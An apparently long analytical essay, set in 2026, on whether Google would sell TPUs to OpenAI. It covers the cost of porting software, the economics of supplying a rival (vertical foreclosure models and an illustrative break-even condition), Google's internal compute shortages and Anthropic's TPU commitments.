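Moving a kernel to TPUs sometimes means changing its method. In a mixture-of-experts model, a common kernel sorts pieces of text by the expert that will handle them, sends them to the right chips and gathers the results. TPUs are slow at sorting, and the kernel left their arithmetic units idle while data travelled between chips. Google's engineers replaced it with a kernel that skips the sorting, handles one expert per chip at a time and moves data while the chip calculates. Patel and colleagues report that the new kernel ran three to four times as fast. A company that moved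 its old kernels to TPUs without redesigning them could lose the TPU's whole cost advantage.

A model may suit one chip better than another. The Chinese company DeepSeek chose the shape of its model's experts to fit Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and the result runs poorly on TPUs, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. OpenAI might therefore gain more by designing a future model for TPUs than by moving an existing one to them.

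Engineers also have to check that the model still gives the same quality of answers. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of a sum can affect its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Two kinds of chip add up long lists in different orders, and a large model does billions of these sums. The differences are usually harmless, but in training a small error can build up over weeks. Engineers compare intermediate results and test scores to find the harmful differences.

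Outsiders have a harder time diagnosing failures on TPUs than Google's own staff do. Patel and colleagues complained in 2025 that users couldn't work out why their programs failed because Google had not published the code of its TPU compiler or of its software for training across several pods.

Inference is easier to move than training, as Tom's Hardware also argues. OpenAI could start with a single popular model and keep serving it from GPUs until the TPU version worked. AI may also shorten the move. OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño so that AI could program it, and models that can write kernels for a new chip can presumably help with TPUs, although a closed compiler will cause the same problems for them.

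OpenAI seems to be preparing for at least some of this. Parekh reads a lot into its advertisement for one TPU engineer: "That's not a test drive. That's a team." The advertisement does suggest that OpenAI wants its best models to run on TPUs. It also mentions training, which is notable because the reported aim in 2025 was cheaper inference. But it doesn't specify how many chips OpenAI wants or when. Hiring one senior engineer also costs little compared with any chip order, so OpenAI might well do it just to improve its bargaining position with Nvidia.

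### The case against buying

LeMagIT calls the purchase debatable and doubts that OpenAI can count on making a profit by reselling the extra computing time, presumably as access to its models.

The worry is reasonable because OpenAI would be adding to commitments that are already too large for its current business, and it's uncertain whether it can pay for them all. TPU prices include a profit for Google and for Broadcom or another design partner, while Jalapeño might do some of the same work without OpenAI having to pay a rival. A buyer also bears the loss if the chips become outdated quickly or demand falls short. Huang points out that Nvidia's systems are easy to pass on to another user because so many companies can run them. In late 2025 Dylan Patel thought only about ten customers were sophisticated enough to buy TPUs directly, so OpenAI might struggle to find another user for its own.

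The cost of moving the software is a weaker objection, at least for a large order. If 100 engineers worked on it for a year at $1 million each, they would cost $100 million. Crux seems to be paying Google about $34 million per megawatt, so the engineers would add 0.3% to the cost of a one-gigawatt order, but almost 30% to the cost of a 10-megawatt trial. Small orders of TPUs therefore make little financial sense for OpenAI, unless it expects to buy more later or get better terms from Nvidia.

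The risk of idle chips depends on demand. As long as OpenAI has more paying work than its chips can handle, each additional TPU makes money if customers pay more for its output than it costs to buy and run. OpenAI could also give the TPUs its steadiest work and keep the more flexible GPUs for experiments. If demand weakened, though, it would still owe rent and payments on its other contracts, and cheaper chips would not help much. Renting TPUs for a few years would limit that risk, but the owner would charge for taking on the risk.

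## Why would Google supply a direct competitor?

Companies in other industries often sell to their competitors. *How to compete?* (Fanti and Scrimitore, 2017) cites BMW, which has supplied diesel engines to Toyota, and Samsung, which sells LCD panels to Sony. Economists call such a seller a vertically integrated supplier because it makes an input and also competes with the companies that buy it. The seller earns a profit on the input but may lose sales of its own product to a stronger rival. Whether it should sell depends largely on what the rival would do otherwise.

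No Google executive appears to have said publicly why the company would sell TPUs to OpenAI in particular. Google has given reasons for selling them in general, but any explanation specific to OpenAI is inference.

### The case for refusing

A company can profit from a rival's higher costs without driving it out of business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm and many small ones that take its price as given. If the dominant firm gets the government to adopt a product standard that raises everyone's costs, the small firms produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. For example, if the standard adds $2 to its cost per unit and raises the price by $5, it earns $3 more on each unit, even if it sells no more than before.

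The same reasoning applies to inputs. A dominant firm that buys one of its suppliers may be able to raise the price its rivals pay. It loses some profit on the input, but Salop and Scheffman show that it can gain more on its final product. By this logic, Google would gain from refusing to sell TPUs if that forced OpenAI to pay much more for computing or use less of it, and Gemini won customers as a result.

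*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) models a supplier that stops selling to a rival. In AI terms, two chip makers sell identical chips to two AI companies, and competition keeps the price of chips at cost. One chip maker then merges with one of the AI companies and stops supplying the other. The remaining chip maker no longer has a competitor, so it raises its price, which increases the costs of the merged company's rival.

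This works only if the merged company can commit to staying out of the market, or at least to a minimum price. Hart and Tirole (1990), among others, objected that it would be tempted to break such a promise. Suppose the other chip maker charges the rival $10 for a chip that costs $6 to make. The merged company could offer the same chip for $9.99 and earn $3.99. The rival's costs would barely change, so the merged company would lose almost nothing on its own AI products. The other chip maker would then cut its price too, and the two would undercut each other until the price fell back to cost.

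Ordover and colleagues replied that the merged company would avoid cutting its price if suppliers bid openly against each other, because it would expect the other supplier to respond to each cut with another. But Choi and Yi (1996) point out in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure with Investment* that the buyer could ask for sealed bids. OpenAI negotiates its chip contracts in private, so Nvidia presumably can't see what Google offers, and Ordover and colleagues' reply doesn't fit this market well.

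A company can make a refusal to supply rivals credible in other ways. In the survey *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration*, Riordan (2005) mentions a reputation for keeping the input to oneself and a design that doesn't work with rivals' products. Choi and Yi add that the merged company could invest less in making its input cheaper, since with higher costs it would gain less from undercutting the other supplier. Google has been doing the opposite of all three. It sells TPUs to outsiders, is making them work better with PyTorch, and spends heavily on improving them.

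Google could still refuse to supply OpenAI while supplying others, but the model of Ordover and colleagues depends on the remaining supplier facing no competition, and OpenAI can also buy from Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Amazon. A refusal might also encourage OpenAI to make more of its own chips, as it is already doing with Jalapeño. Riordan notes that cutting off a rival can be a mistake for this reason.

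A more worrying argument for refusing depends on timing. Fumagalli and Motta (2018) show in *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* that a supplier may gain by sacrificing profit now if this deprives an efficient rival of profits it needs to succeed. OpenAI may be vulnerable to this because it has promised to pay for far more computing than its current business supports. But refusing to sell it a few TPUs would probably not be decisive, since OpenAI's existing and planned Nvidia capacity is about 12 gigawatts.

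### The case for selling

Economists of the Chicago School argued that a supplier with a monopoly on an input doesn't need to drive its customers out of business, because it can collect the whole monopoly profit by charging enough for the input, and it can't collect the same profit twice. Riordan explains that the simplest version of this argument assumes perfect competition among the customers. That assumption is clearly wrong for frontier AI.

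Arya, Mittendorf and Sappington (2008) examined a case closer to Google's, in which the supplier has one competitor that sells a somewhat different product. The competitor has to buy one unit of the input for each unit it makes, and only the supplier sells it. Fanti and Scrimitore set out the equations. The price of each company's product is

price = a − own quantity − γ × the other company's quantity

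where *a* is the most that any customer would pay, and γ (gamma) measures how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated to nearly 1 for almost identical. The supplier first sets the price of the input. In one version of the model, both companies then choose how much to sell.

Suppose a = $100, γ = 0.5, and there are no other costs. If the supplier refuses to sell the input, it has the market to itself and does best by selling 50 units at $50, for a profit of $2,500. If it sells the input, its best price is about $49. The competitor then makes about 14 units, and the supplier earns $678 on the input. The supplier's own sales fall to about 47 units at $47, so it earns $333 less on them. Its total profit is therefore $2,845, 14% more than if it had refused.

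The supplier gains because the competitor's product appeals to some customers who would not have bought the supplier's. If the products are more alike, with γ = 0.9, selling the input raises the supplier's profit by less than 1%. If they are identical, the supplier earns the most by selling the competitor nothing.

Google differs from the supplier in the model in two ways. Google is not the only source of AI chips, so a refusal would do less damage to OpenAI than the model implies. Google also has to give up chips it could use itself, while the supplier in the model can make as much of the input as it likes.

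Supplying a rival can also make the supplier compete less hard. Google might win a customer from OpenAI by cutting the price of Gemini. But if OpenAI pays Google for computing in proportion to its sales, Google loses some of that income and has less reason to cut the price. Arya and colleagues found that a supplier that also competes with its customer earns more when the companies compete on price than when they compete on quantity, the reverse of the usual result, and that consumers are worse off.

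In *On Vertical Mergers and Their Competitive Effects*, Chen (2001) found a similar "collusive effect" alongside gains in efficiency. In Chen's model, the rival may choose to pay the integrated supplier more than the competitive price because doing so leads the supplier to compete less aggressively. Riordan calls this "a deal with the devil". But the next-best supplier's costs limit the price that the most efficient supplier can set in Chen's model, according to *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation*. Chen found that the overall effect on competition depends on the cost of switching suppliers and on how different the final products are.

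The form of payment also matters. *Strategic incentives when supplying to rivals* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2017) finds that a monopoly supplier charging a flat price per unit wants its rival to sell slightly more, but one that also charges a fixed fee may want the rival to sell less. OpenAI reportedly wants to buy TPUs, not rent them. Google would then earn most of its profit at the time of sale, and nothing more when ChatGPT gained users unless OpenAI bought more chips. Wanting ChatGPT to grow is therefore probably a weak motive for selling, and nobody has reported that either company has it in mind.

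### A condition for selling

The main considerations fit into one inequality. Google gains from selling to OpenAI if

**m + b > dL + s**

where each amount is in billions of dollars per gigawatt of TPUs:

- *m* is Google's profit on the chips.
- *b* is the wider benefit to its chip business.
- *d* is the share of the order that adds to OpenAI's compute instead of replacing other chips.
- *L* is the Gemini profit that Google would lose to a stronger OpenAI if the whole order were additional.
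- *s* is the profit Google forgoes by not using the chips itself.

dL is the damage done by a stronger competitor, and s is what Google loses by having fewer chips for its own use. A lost Gemini customer counts only once, in dL if they leave because OpenAI has improved, or in s if they leave because Google lacks the chips to serve them.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that m = 10, b = 0 and L = 20.

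| Share additional (d) | Forgone profit (s) | Gain (m + b) | Cost (dL + s) | Google's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Sell |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | Refuse |
| 0.25 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Refuse |

Google breaks even when d = (m + b − s) / L. In the example, this break-even value is 0.5 if Google has no other use for the chips, but only 0.2 if it could earn 6 by keeping them. A moderate chip shortage can therefore make an otherwise worthwhile sale a net loss for Google, even if the sale does little to help OpenAI.

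The economic models describe special cases of this condition. When the merged chip maker undercuts its competitor by a cent, d is practically 0, so the chip maker should sell as long as it makes any profit. In Arya and colleagues' model, d is 1, because the rival can't make anything without the input. Even so, the supplier with the moderately different product should sell, because it earns $678 on the input and loses only $333 elsewhere.

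The condition compares selling to OpenAI with keeping the chips, but Google could also sell them to other customers. If a customer that isn't a rival would pay the same price, Google should normally supply that customer first. An order from OpenAI is most attractive when OpenAI offers better terms than others do, or when Google can make more TPUs than its other customers and its own researchers want.

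### Would the chips make OpenAI stronger?

The best argument for selling is that OpenAI can buy chips elsewhere. If Google refused and OpenAI bought the same amount of computing from Nvidia, Google would lose the sale and gain nothing.

How much of an order would be additional depends on what OpenAI is short of:

- If it lacks buildings with enough power, TPUs take up space that other chips would have filled, and d is close to 0.
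- If it lacks money, cheaper chips let it buy somewhat more. Suppose that TPUs cost 20% less than the alternative. The money for 1 gigawatt of other chips then buys 1.25 gigawatts of TPUs, so d is 0.2 even though OpenAI spends no more.
- If it can't get enough chips at any reasonable price, nearly all the TPUs are additional, and d is close to 1.

A shortage of chips is the strongest objection to the argument that OpenAI can go elsewhere. If OpenAI wants TPUs because it needs capacity quickly, as Bloomberg's report suggests, other suppliers probably can't deliver enough in time. This need best explains OpenAI's interest, but it also gives Google a reason to hesitate, since refusing to sell could hold OpenAI back.

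Still, Google couldn't keep chips from OpenAI just by selling its TPUs to someone else. If Meta leases more TPUs, it may need fewer of Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia can offer some of those to OpenAI. OpenAI's supply may therefore depend almost as much on whether Google sells TPUs to outsiders at all as on whether it sells them to OpenAI. But Meta might keep all its GPUs and use the TPUs to run more models, which would leave Nvidia with no extra GPUs to offer OpenAI.

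The value of d is also likely to change over time. TPUs delivered in 2027 could mostly provide computing capacity that OpenAI would not otherwise have, since it will probably have few Jalapeño chips that year and the Ohio campus is unlikely to open until 2028. By 2029, the same TPUs might be doing work that other chips could have done. In that case Google would mainly be selling OpenAI earlier access to capacity, which could still be valuable in a market where new models appear every few months.

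Even additional computing power harms Google only if OpenAI uses it to take business from Google. Some of OpenAI's new customers would come from Anthropic rather than Gemini, which would affect Google less directly, and others would be new to AI. ChatGPT also competes with Google's search engine, so Google would lose advertising revenue if more people asked ChatGPT for advice on what to buy. A cautious estimate of L would include that loss.

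L might be fairly small for now, because Gemini has more demand than Google can serve. According to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the October earnings call, Pichai said that use of Argon, a new Gemini model, grew 3.5 times as fast in its first week on Google's developer platform as use of Gemini 3 had, despite limited computing capacity. If other customers are waiting, Google loses little when one leaves for OpenAI. But each TPU it sells could have served those waiting customers, so the shortage also raises s.

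### What Google might gain

The possible motives differ in how directly they come from Google:

| Possible motive | Term it affects | Whose reason it is |
|---|---|---|
| Earn money from customers who want their own hardware | m | Google's own |
| Spread design costs and help pay for the next generation | b | Google's own |
| Use buildings and power that Google doesn't have | s | Google's own, in part |
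| Avoid losing a sale that OpenAI would make elsewhere | d | Inferred |
| Get better terms from manufacturers | b | Inferred |
| Improve TPU software through outside use | b | Inferred |
| Weaken Nvidia | b | Inferred |

The simplest motive is profit on the hardware. Kurian, quoted by Haranas, sees "significant added value" for buyers in what comes with the chips, such as the software. If he is right, Google should be able to charge for those extras as well as the chips.

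Google may find it hard to make money from OpenAI, though. OpenAI can use competing suppliers' offers to negotiate better terms, and Google may need to lower its price to offset the cost of adapting OpenAI's software. Both could make m much smaller than the profit on a sale to a trading firm.

Riordan explains that a supplier that also competes with its customer loses less when talks drag on, because its own product benefits while the customer goes without the input. Until they sign a deal with OpenAI, AMD and Google both forgo income on the chips, but Google benefits because Gemini faces a weaker competitor in the meantime. Google can therefore hold out for a better price, unless OpenAI can quickly get the same capacity elsewhere.

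#### Design costs and manufacturers

Pichai's argument about economies of scale is easy to overstate. Google has to pay to design a TPU whether or not OpenAI buys any, so selling more chips lowers the design cost per chip but not the total. Google's financial gain is the profit on the extra sales, which m already includes, so adding it to b would count it twice.

Selling to more buyers could also lead Google to develop better chips, or to develop them sooner, which would benefit Gemini too. A larger market can justify expensive improvements that would not be worth making for Google's own use. The objection is that Google already has more than enough demand to justify a next generation of chips. Anthropic, Meta and Google's own products should provide most of the volume, so losing OpenAI's order would probably not change Google's plans much.

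In normal times, larger orders could also help Google get better prices and more reliable deliveries from TSMC and the memory manufacturers. During a shortage, however, OpenAI's order would compete with Google's own needs for the same factories and memory, and could raise the price Google pays.

There is no sign that Google is pursuing the more aggressive strategy of buying up scarce components partly to raise its competitors' costs, and Riordan's model suggests it has little reason to. In that model, the strategy works because the integrated firm supplies some of the input itself and so avoids part of the price increase. Google makes neither its own memory nor its own processors, so it would have to pay the higher prices too, just as Nvidia would.

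#### Better software

OpenAI's engineers would probably find faults in Google's software that Google's own staff had missed, and push Google to support the methods that other developers use. That would make TPUs easier for future buyers to adopt, which could be valuable given how much the lack of familiar tools has limited their use.

But OpenAI would have little reason to share its best work. It could write fast kernels for its own models and keep them private, as AI companies often do. Google can also learn from other demanding users. Anthropic has long experience with TPUs, and Meta, which created PyTorch, is working with Google on its TPU version. OpenAI's contribution would have to go well beyond theirs to add much to b.

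The deal would also help the reputation of Google's chips, even if OpenAI shared no code. If Nvidia's best-known customer ran its models on TPUs, other companies might conclude that they could too. The Information called the plan a boost for a rising competitor to Nvidia. But Anthropic's large TPU commitments already provide similar reassurance, and the publicity would backfire if OpenAI had trouble moving its models.

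#### Weakening Nvidia

Nvidia spends part of its profits on deals that support Google's competitors, including OpenAI. Each order that moves to TPUs could leave Nvidia less money for such deals and make other customers more willing to switch.

This motive is much weaker while demand for GPUs exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell the ones OpenAI doesn't take to another customer. A TPU order would therefore hardly reduce Nvidia's revenue. The harm would come later, when supply caught up and Nvidia had to compete harder on price.

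It isn't obvious that Google should want Nvidia to cut its prices. Google's rivals pay Nvidia a large profit on each GPU, while Google can train Gemini on TPUs, which it designs itself. If competition from TPUs forced Nvidia to charge less, Google would save on its own Nvidia purchases, but OpenAI and most of its other AI competitors would also pay less for computing, and Google would lose part of its cost advantage. OpenAI could also use an offer from Google to negotiate cheaper GPUs and then buy very few TPUs. Google would then have helped a competitor for almost no revenue.

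So weakening Nvidia makes sense mainly if Google expects the chip business to be worth more than the advantage its chips give Gemini. Parekh thinks Google's strategy has shifted in roughly this direction. He describes TPUs as Google's former "secret sauce", now becoming "merchant silicon", meaning chips sold to any buyer. That fits the sales to Oracle and Crux, but Google hasn't said it would accept a weaker position for Gemini in return.

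Google's executives talk as if it doesn't have to choose. Kurian credits the strong quarter to chips, models, data and other products "all designed to work together", according to Haranas. Ben Kessler, who runs the Google Cloud reseller 66degrees, said that no other company offers the full range. If customers value the combination, OpenAI could buy the chips without getting the rest of Google's advantage. But OpenAI already has strong models and many customers, so cheaper computing might be what it lacks.

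*OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026), a report on the OpenAI plan by the Chinese news agency 财联社, states that Vahdat said the next generation of AI would need diverse computing, in the statement announcing the Oracle agreement. This is a reason for customers to use several kinds of chip, but it does little to explain why Google would sell to a competitor.

### Selling on worse terms

Google could sell chips to OpenAI but on worse terms than it gives other customers. Economists use the term "input foreclosure" when a supplier puts rivals at a disadvantage through methods such as raising the price, reducing the quality or limiting the quantity (Zenger, 2020, *Analyzing Vertical Mergers*).

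Google could reduce the damage to Gemini by selling OpenAI an older generation of TPUs, delivering them later than to other customers, or limiting the order. It may have done something similar in 2025, when it reportedly rented TPUs to OpenAI but kept the most powerful ones back. With any of these restrictions, though, OpenAI would pay less or look elsewhere.

There is some evidence that integrated suppliers behave this way. Riordan describes a study by Gilbert and Hastings, who found that an oil refiner with its own petrol stations charged higher wholesale prices in cities where it competed more with independent stations. Other studies found that American cable companies that owned television channels were less likely to carry certain competing channels. But the evidence is mixed, since early results suggested that mergers between cement and concrete producers lowered the price of concrete.

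The comparison with petrol suggests that Google might charge OpenAI more than it charges a trading firm for the same TPUs. In the invented example, with d = 0.5 and s = 0, Google breaks even on a sale to OpenAI at a profit of $10 billion per gigawatt, whereas a sale to a company that doesn't compete with Gemini would be worthwhile at any profit. The more easily OpenAI can buy from Nvidia or AMD instead, the less extra Google could charge. But Google would also need less extra, because less of the order would add to OpenAI's total computing capacity.

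## Does selling TPUs leave less computing power for Gemini?

How much Google gives up by selling TPUs to OpenAI depends on how badly Google needs the chips itself. Google says it doesn't have enough computing capacity, and some of its researchers have complained publicly about the shortage.

### Researchers waiting for chips

On 18 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Google's AI researchers were competing for TPUs with paying customers and with the company's search and cloud businesses. The Star (2026) reprinted the full article as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*. Within days, The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* retold the story and blamed the competition on sales to Anthropic and Meta. In October, Constantin repeated that explanation in an article on OpenAI's plan.

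Bloomberg's examples don't support the claim that selling TPUs leaves less computing power for Gemini very well, because the ones with dates come from before Google's largest outside deals. In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, concluded that he would never get enough compute there to improve how models understand images, and he later left to found a startup. Google Cloud (2025) didn't announce until October of that year that Anthropic would get access to up to a million TPUs. Dai also recalled that Google paused some research projects for about a quarter in 2024, but it did so to free chips for a large training run of its own.

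Outside customers may have contributed to the shortage of computing power inside Google, since it was already renting TPUs to Anthropic and others by mid-2025. Some current and former employees told Bloomberg that they sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers. But several of the people Bloomberg named now run startups, which gives them a reason to describe Google as a frustrating place to work. One of them, Anna Goldie, said Google offered her more computing power to persuade her to stay, which suggests that Google could find chips for a researcher when it wanted to.

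The complaints also come mostly from people whose ideas lay outside the main Gemini effort. One exception is Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini and thought Google gave too little compute to the later stages of training, but he left in 2024 and was objecting to Google's priorities. These complaints don't show that sales to outsiders left Gemini as a whole short of compute.

### Who gets the chips first

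Google has described its priorities for computing power but hasn't published the percentage each one gets. When an analyst asked on Alphabet's April call how Pichai divides scarce capacity, he said he starts with what DeepMind needs to develop frontier models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do". Google then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and its cloud business. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reports that in August Pichai still called compute for frontier models the "first priority".

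Those priorities apply when Google makes its plans. Once it has signed a contract with a cloud customer, it can't easily take the capacity back, whereas a researcher inside Google can lose chips at short notice. Dai said a startup that pays for a year of compute knows it will get it. The SemiAnalysis article *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) criticises Google for selling to Gemini's rivals on long contracts with no way to return the chips to DeepMind. The article says Meta and SpaceX also sell spare capacity but can reclaim it for their own researchers.

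So far Google seems to have kept enough computing power to train its main models and let other work run short. In April Pichai said cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said the company was still "supply constrained" but had started its most ambitious pre-training run yet (the first and usually largest stage of building a model), for Gemini 4. By October the new model Argon was finished, but the shortage was limiting how many customers could use it.

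Even so, use of Google's models has grown quickly. According to Alphabet's earnings calls, customers who connect their software directly to the models were processing 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per minute at the end of 2025, then 16 billion, 22 billion and nearly 32 billion in the next three quarters. Kan and colleagues took the slower growth in the second quarter as a sign of Gemini's decline, but growth picked up slightly in the third. We can't tell from these figures how much faster use would have grown with more chips.

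Many companies also use Gemini through Google Cloud, so some of the computing power that goes to cloud customers runs Google's own models.

### Renting and selling use different resources

Google gives up less when it sells a TPU to a customer with its own data centre than when it rents one out, because it keeps the space and electricity needed to run the chip. In the first quarter of 2026, about 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. A buyer who provides the building saves Google much of that 40%.

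A simple formula shows when this matters. Suppose Google obtains enough TPUs to use *C* gigawatts and has powered space for *P* gigawatts. It rents out *R* gigawatts of TPUs in its own buildings and sells *H* gigawatts of hardware for use elsewhere. Its own products and research can then use

**the smaller of (C − R − H) and (P − R)**

The first amount is the chips Google has left, and the second is the space it has left to run them. With invented values of C = 10 and P = 7, the results are:

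| Rented out (R) | Sold as hardware (H) | Chips left | Space left | Google's own compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Renting out 3 gigawatts of TPUs in its data centers leaves Google with 3 gigawatts less compute for its own use. Selling 3 gigawatts of TPUs doesn't reduce its compute, because it had no room for those chips. If it sold 5 gigawatts, it would lose 2 gigawatts that it could have used itself.

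Whether a sale to OpenAI would hurt Gemini depends on whether Google has a greater shortage of chips or of places to run them. If the greater shortage is of places, the forgone profit *s* in the condition for selling is close to zero.

### Chips, memory and power

In April, Google's Vahdat cited shortages of both power and chips. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, put more weight on hardware, blaming "a few suppliers of a few key components", The Next Web reports.

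TSMC is one of these suppliers. After a processor is made, it needs advanced packaging, which mounts it and its memory stacks side by side on a base with thousands of very fine connections. Nvidia's GPUs need the same kind of packaging, and a shortage of it can delay finished chips even when there are plenty of processors. Google's newer design partners, MediaTek and Marvell, may help it develop more kinds of chip, but they don't add to TSMC's factory space.

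The Next Web reports that high-bandwidth memory is the most frequently mentioned bottleneck. A million TPU 8i chips would need 288 million gigabytes. A large order from OpenAI could leave less memory for DeepMind's TPUs and for Nvidia's GPUs, slightly reducing the number of GPUs available to everyone else.

The amount of TPU capacity going to outside customers is growing fast. Anthropic alone was due to receive about 1 gigawatt in 2026, and The Next Web reports that it will get another 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom from 2027. Anthropic (2026) mentioned only "multiple gigawatts" when it announced that agreement. The Next Web also lists 5 gigawatts over five years as part of a deal in which Google will invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. If the 3.5 and 5 gigawatts don't overlap, the total is 8.5 gigawatts.

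Electricity is also a limit, but one that depends on the site. Google Cloud said Anthropic's million TPUs would come with "well over a gigawatt" of capacity. That is more than a kilowatt per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, or roughly what an average American home uses. Few places can supply enough extra electricity for a million homes at short notice, and large data centres take years to build. OpenAI's Ohio campus, for example, will probably not open until 2028.

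Money is probably a less immediate obstacle than any of these. Hutcheson uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop frontier compute from growing, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. Alphabet raised its capital spending from $35.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $51.4 billion in the third, but much of that will pay for capacity that isn't ready yet.

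### Why Google is using other companies' capacity

Google plans to use more computing capacity from other companies in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to NetEase's summary of the October earnings call. There are at least two possible reasons why Google would sell its chips while paying others for compute.

Google might be short of data centre space, in which case it makes sense to sell TPUs it has nowhere to put and pay for capacity in someone else's data centre. Or it might have promised too many TPUs to customers and have to replace them with other companies' chips. The sales would then leave Google with less computing power, and it would be buying some of it back, possibly at a higher price.

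The summary refers to third-party "compute", which suggests ready-to-use machines, without specifying what kind. Google is probably short of buildings if it is leasing empty space for its own TPUs, but either explanation could be right if it is renting Nvidia GPUs.

Leasing more space for TPUs would also weaken one reason to sell them, which is that Google has more than it can house. In the invented example, Google had 10 gigawatts of chips and space for 7, so it could sell 3 gigawatts without reducing the computing power it could use. If it leased space for another 2 gigawatts, it could sell only 1 gigawatt before sales reduced its own computing power.

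### Do outside orders increase production?

Google can order more chips when it has more customers, but the formula treats the number as fixed. If Google were buying only for itself, it might order fewer chips for fear of having too many. A signed contract with Anthropic or OpenAI passes some of that risk to the customer, so Google can place a larger order. TSMC and the memory manufacturers prefer to expand for customers who commit early to large amounts. On this view, outside sales don't have to reduce Gemini's supply, and might increase it if suppliers give Google higher priority.

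Google's accounts show that it is ordering ahead for customers. *Google goes cash flow negative for the first time* (James, 2026) reports that its inventory had quadrupled to $10 billion by July. Kurian said in October that all the TPU-related inventory was for contracts customers had already signed. According to Rijo, Alphabet's October filing also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031, although that total alone doesn't show how much is for chips.

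These figures show that customers' contracts lead Google to buy more parts, but not that suppliers make more as a result. If memory manufacturers are already selling everything they can produce, Google's extra memory has to come from another buyer's share or from Google's own future supply. Gemini would be no worse off if it came from another buyer, such as Nvidia.

Kan and colleagues are the main source for the opposite view, that the sales leave less computing power for Gemini. In August they estimated that Google was directly selling Anthropic more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027. That estimate excludes the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents and many more that Google has promised to rent to Anthropic and Meta.

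But that share doesn't say how many chips Google would have had without Anthropic's order. Suppose that Google obtains 100 TPUs and sells 20 of them to Anthropic, which leaves 80 for everything else:

- If Google could have obtained all 100 without the order, it gives up 20, or a fifth of what it could have had.
- If it could have obtained only 90, it gives up 10, or about 11%.
- If it could have obtained 80 or fewer, it gives up nothing.

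The sale therefore does not reduce Gemini's computing power only if at least a fifth of total TPU production would not happen without it. That seems a lot to expect in the short term, because new factories take years to build, but it is more plausible for chips that TSMC will make in 2028 or 2029.

Kan and colleagues went much further and concluded that Gemini had no chance of returning to the frontier. Less than three months later, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which led a widely used index of model performance. The forecast was wrong, but Carbon's success doesn't prove the sales are harmless, because Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4 by July 2026, before most of the chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate had been delivered. Any serious effect would be more likely to appear in the models Google trains in 2027.

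### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the number of TPUs Google keeps for itself each quarter. Google could keep a smaller share of its TPUs and still have more for itself if total production grew fast enough. If it kept 70 of 100 chips one year and 120 of 200 the next, its share would fall from 70% to 60%, but it would keep 50 more chips. Alphabet doesn't publish how many TPUs it keeps and how many it sells. Its accounts give a rough idea, because they count the chips it keeps as capital spending and the ones it is preparing to sell as inventory.

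Production forecasts could also help show whether a sale takes TPUs away from Gemini. SemiAnalysis sells estimates of how many TPUs will be made each quarter and who will receive them. If its forecast for 2028 rose by about a gigawatt after Google signed a one-gigawatt contract, that would suggest the order had increased production. If the total stayed the same and Google's own share shrank, the sale would be leaving fewer TPUs for Gemini and Google's other products. The comparison would be imperfect, because forecasters might raise their estimates for other reasons, such as a new memory factory.

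It would also help to know whether Google has finished TPUs that it doesn't yet have the electricity to run. If it does, it could sell those to OpenAI with almost no effect on Gemini. A delayed training run or tighter limits on the use of Gemini would suggest that the sales were leaving Gemini with less computing power, particularly if either happened while Google was making large deliveries to customers.

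How much an OpenAI order would affect Gemini probably depends most on the delivery date. Suppliers have little time to add production for 2027, so any TPUs OpenAI received that year would probably leave fewer for Google or another TPU customer, unless Google lacked the space to run them. If OpenAI got its TPUs through Oracle, though, its order might not take any more chips away from Gemini, because Google has already agreed to supply Oracle.

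## What would an OpenAI order add to Google's chip business?

Google's chip business has many customers but depends heavily on one, Anthropic. Kurian counts more than 100 significant TPU customers, but a trading firm with a few racks counts the same as an AI developer that fills whole data centres. Alphabet called sales of TPU systems a meaningful contributor to cloud growth in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no figure, as Parekh notes. Those sales were probably still modest, since Kurian told investors that Google's ordinary cloud platform accounted for "the vast majority" of cloud revenue, according to Haranas.

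Alphabet doesn't publish what each customer buys. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Alphabet's 2026 filings refer to Anthropic only as "a private company". The best evidence on the size of TPU orders is what Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing in November 2026.

### Anthropic's $400 billion

Parekh puts Anthropic's TPU-related spending at roughly $400 billion or more. That total has three parts:

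| Part | Amount | Period | Type of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU leases through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five years | Signed leases |
| Google Cloud | $114.5 billion, later $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum spending, not only on TPUs |
| Later TPU capacity | $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic's estimate |

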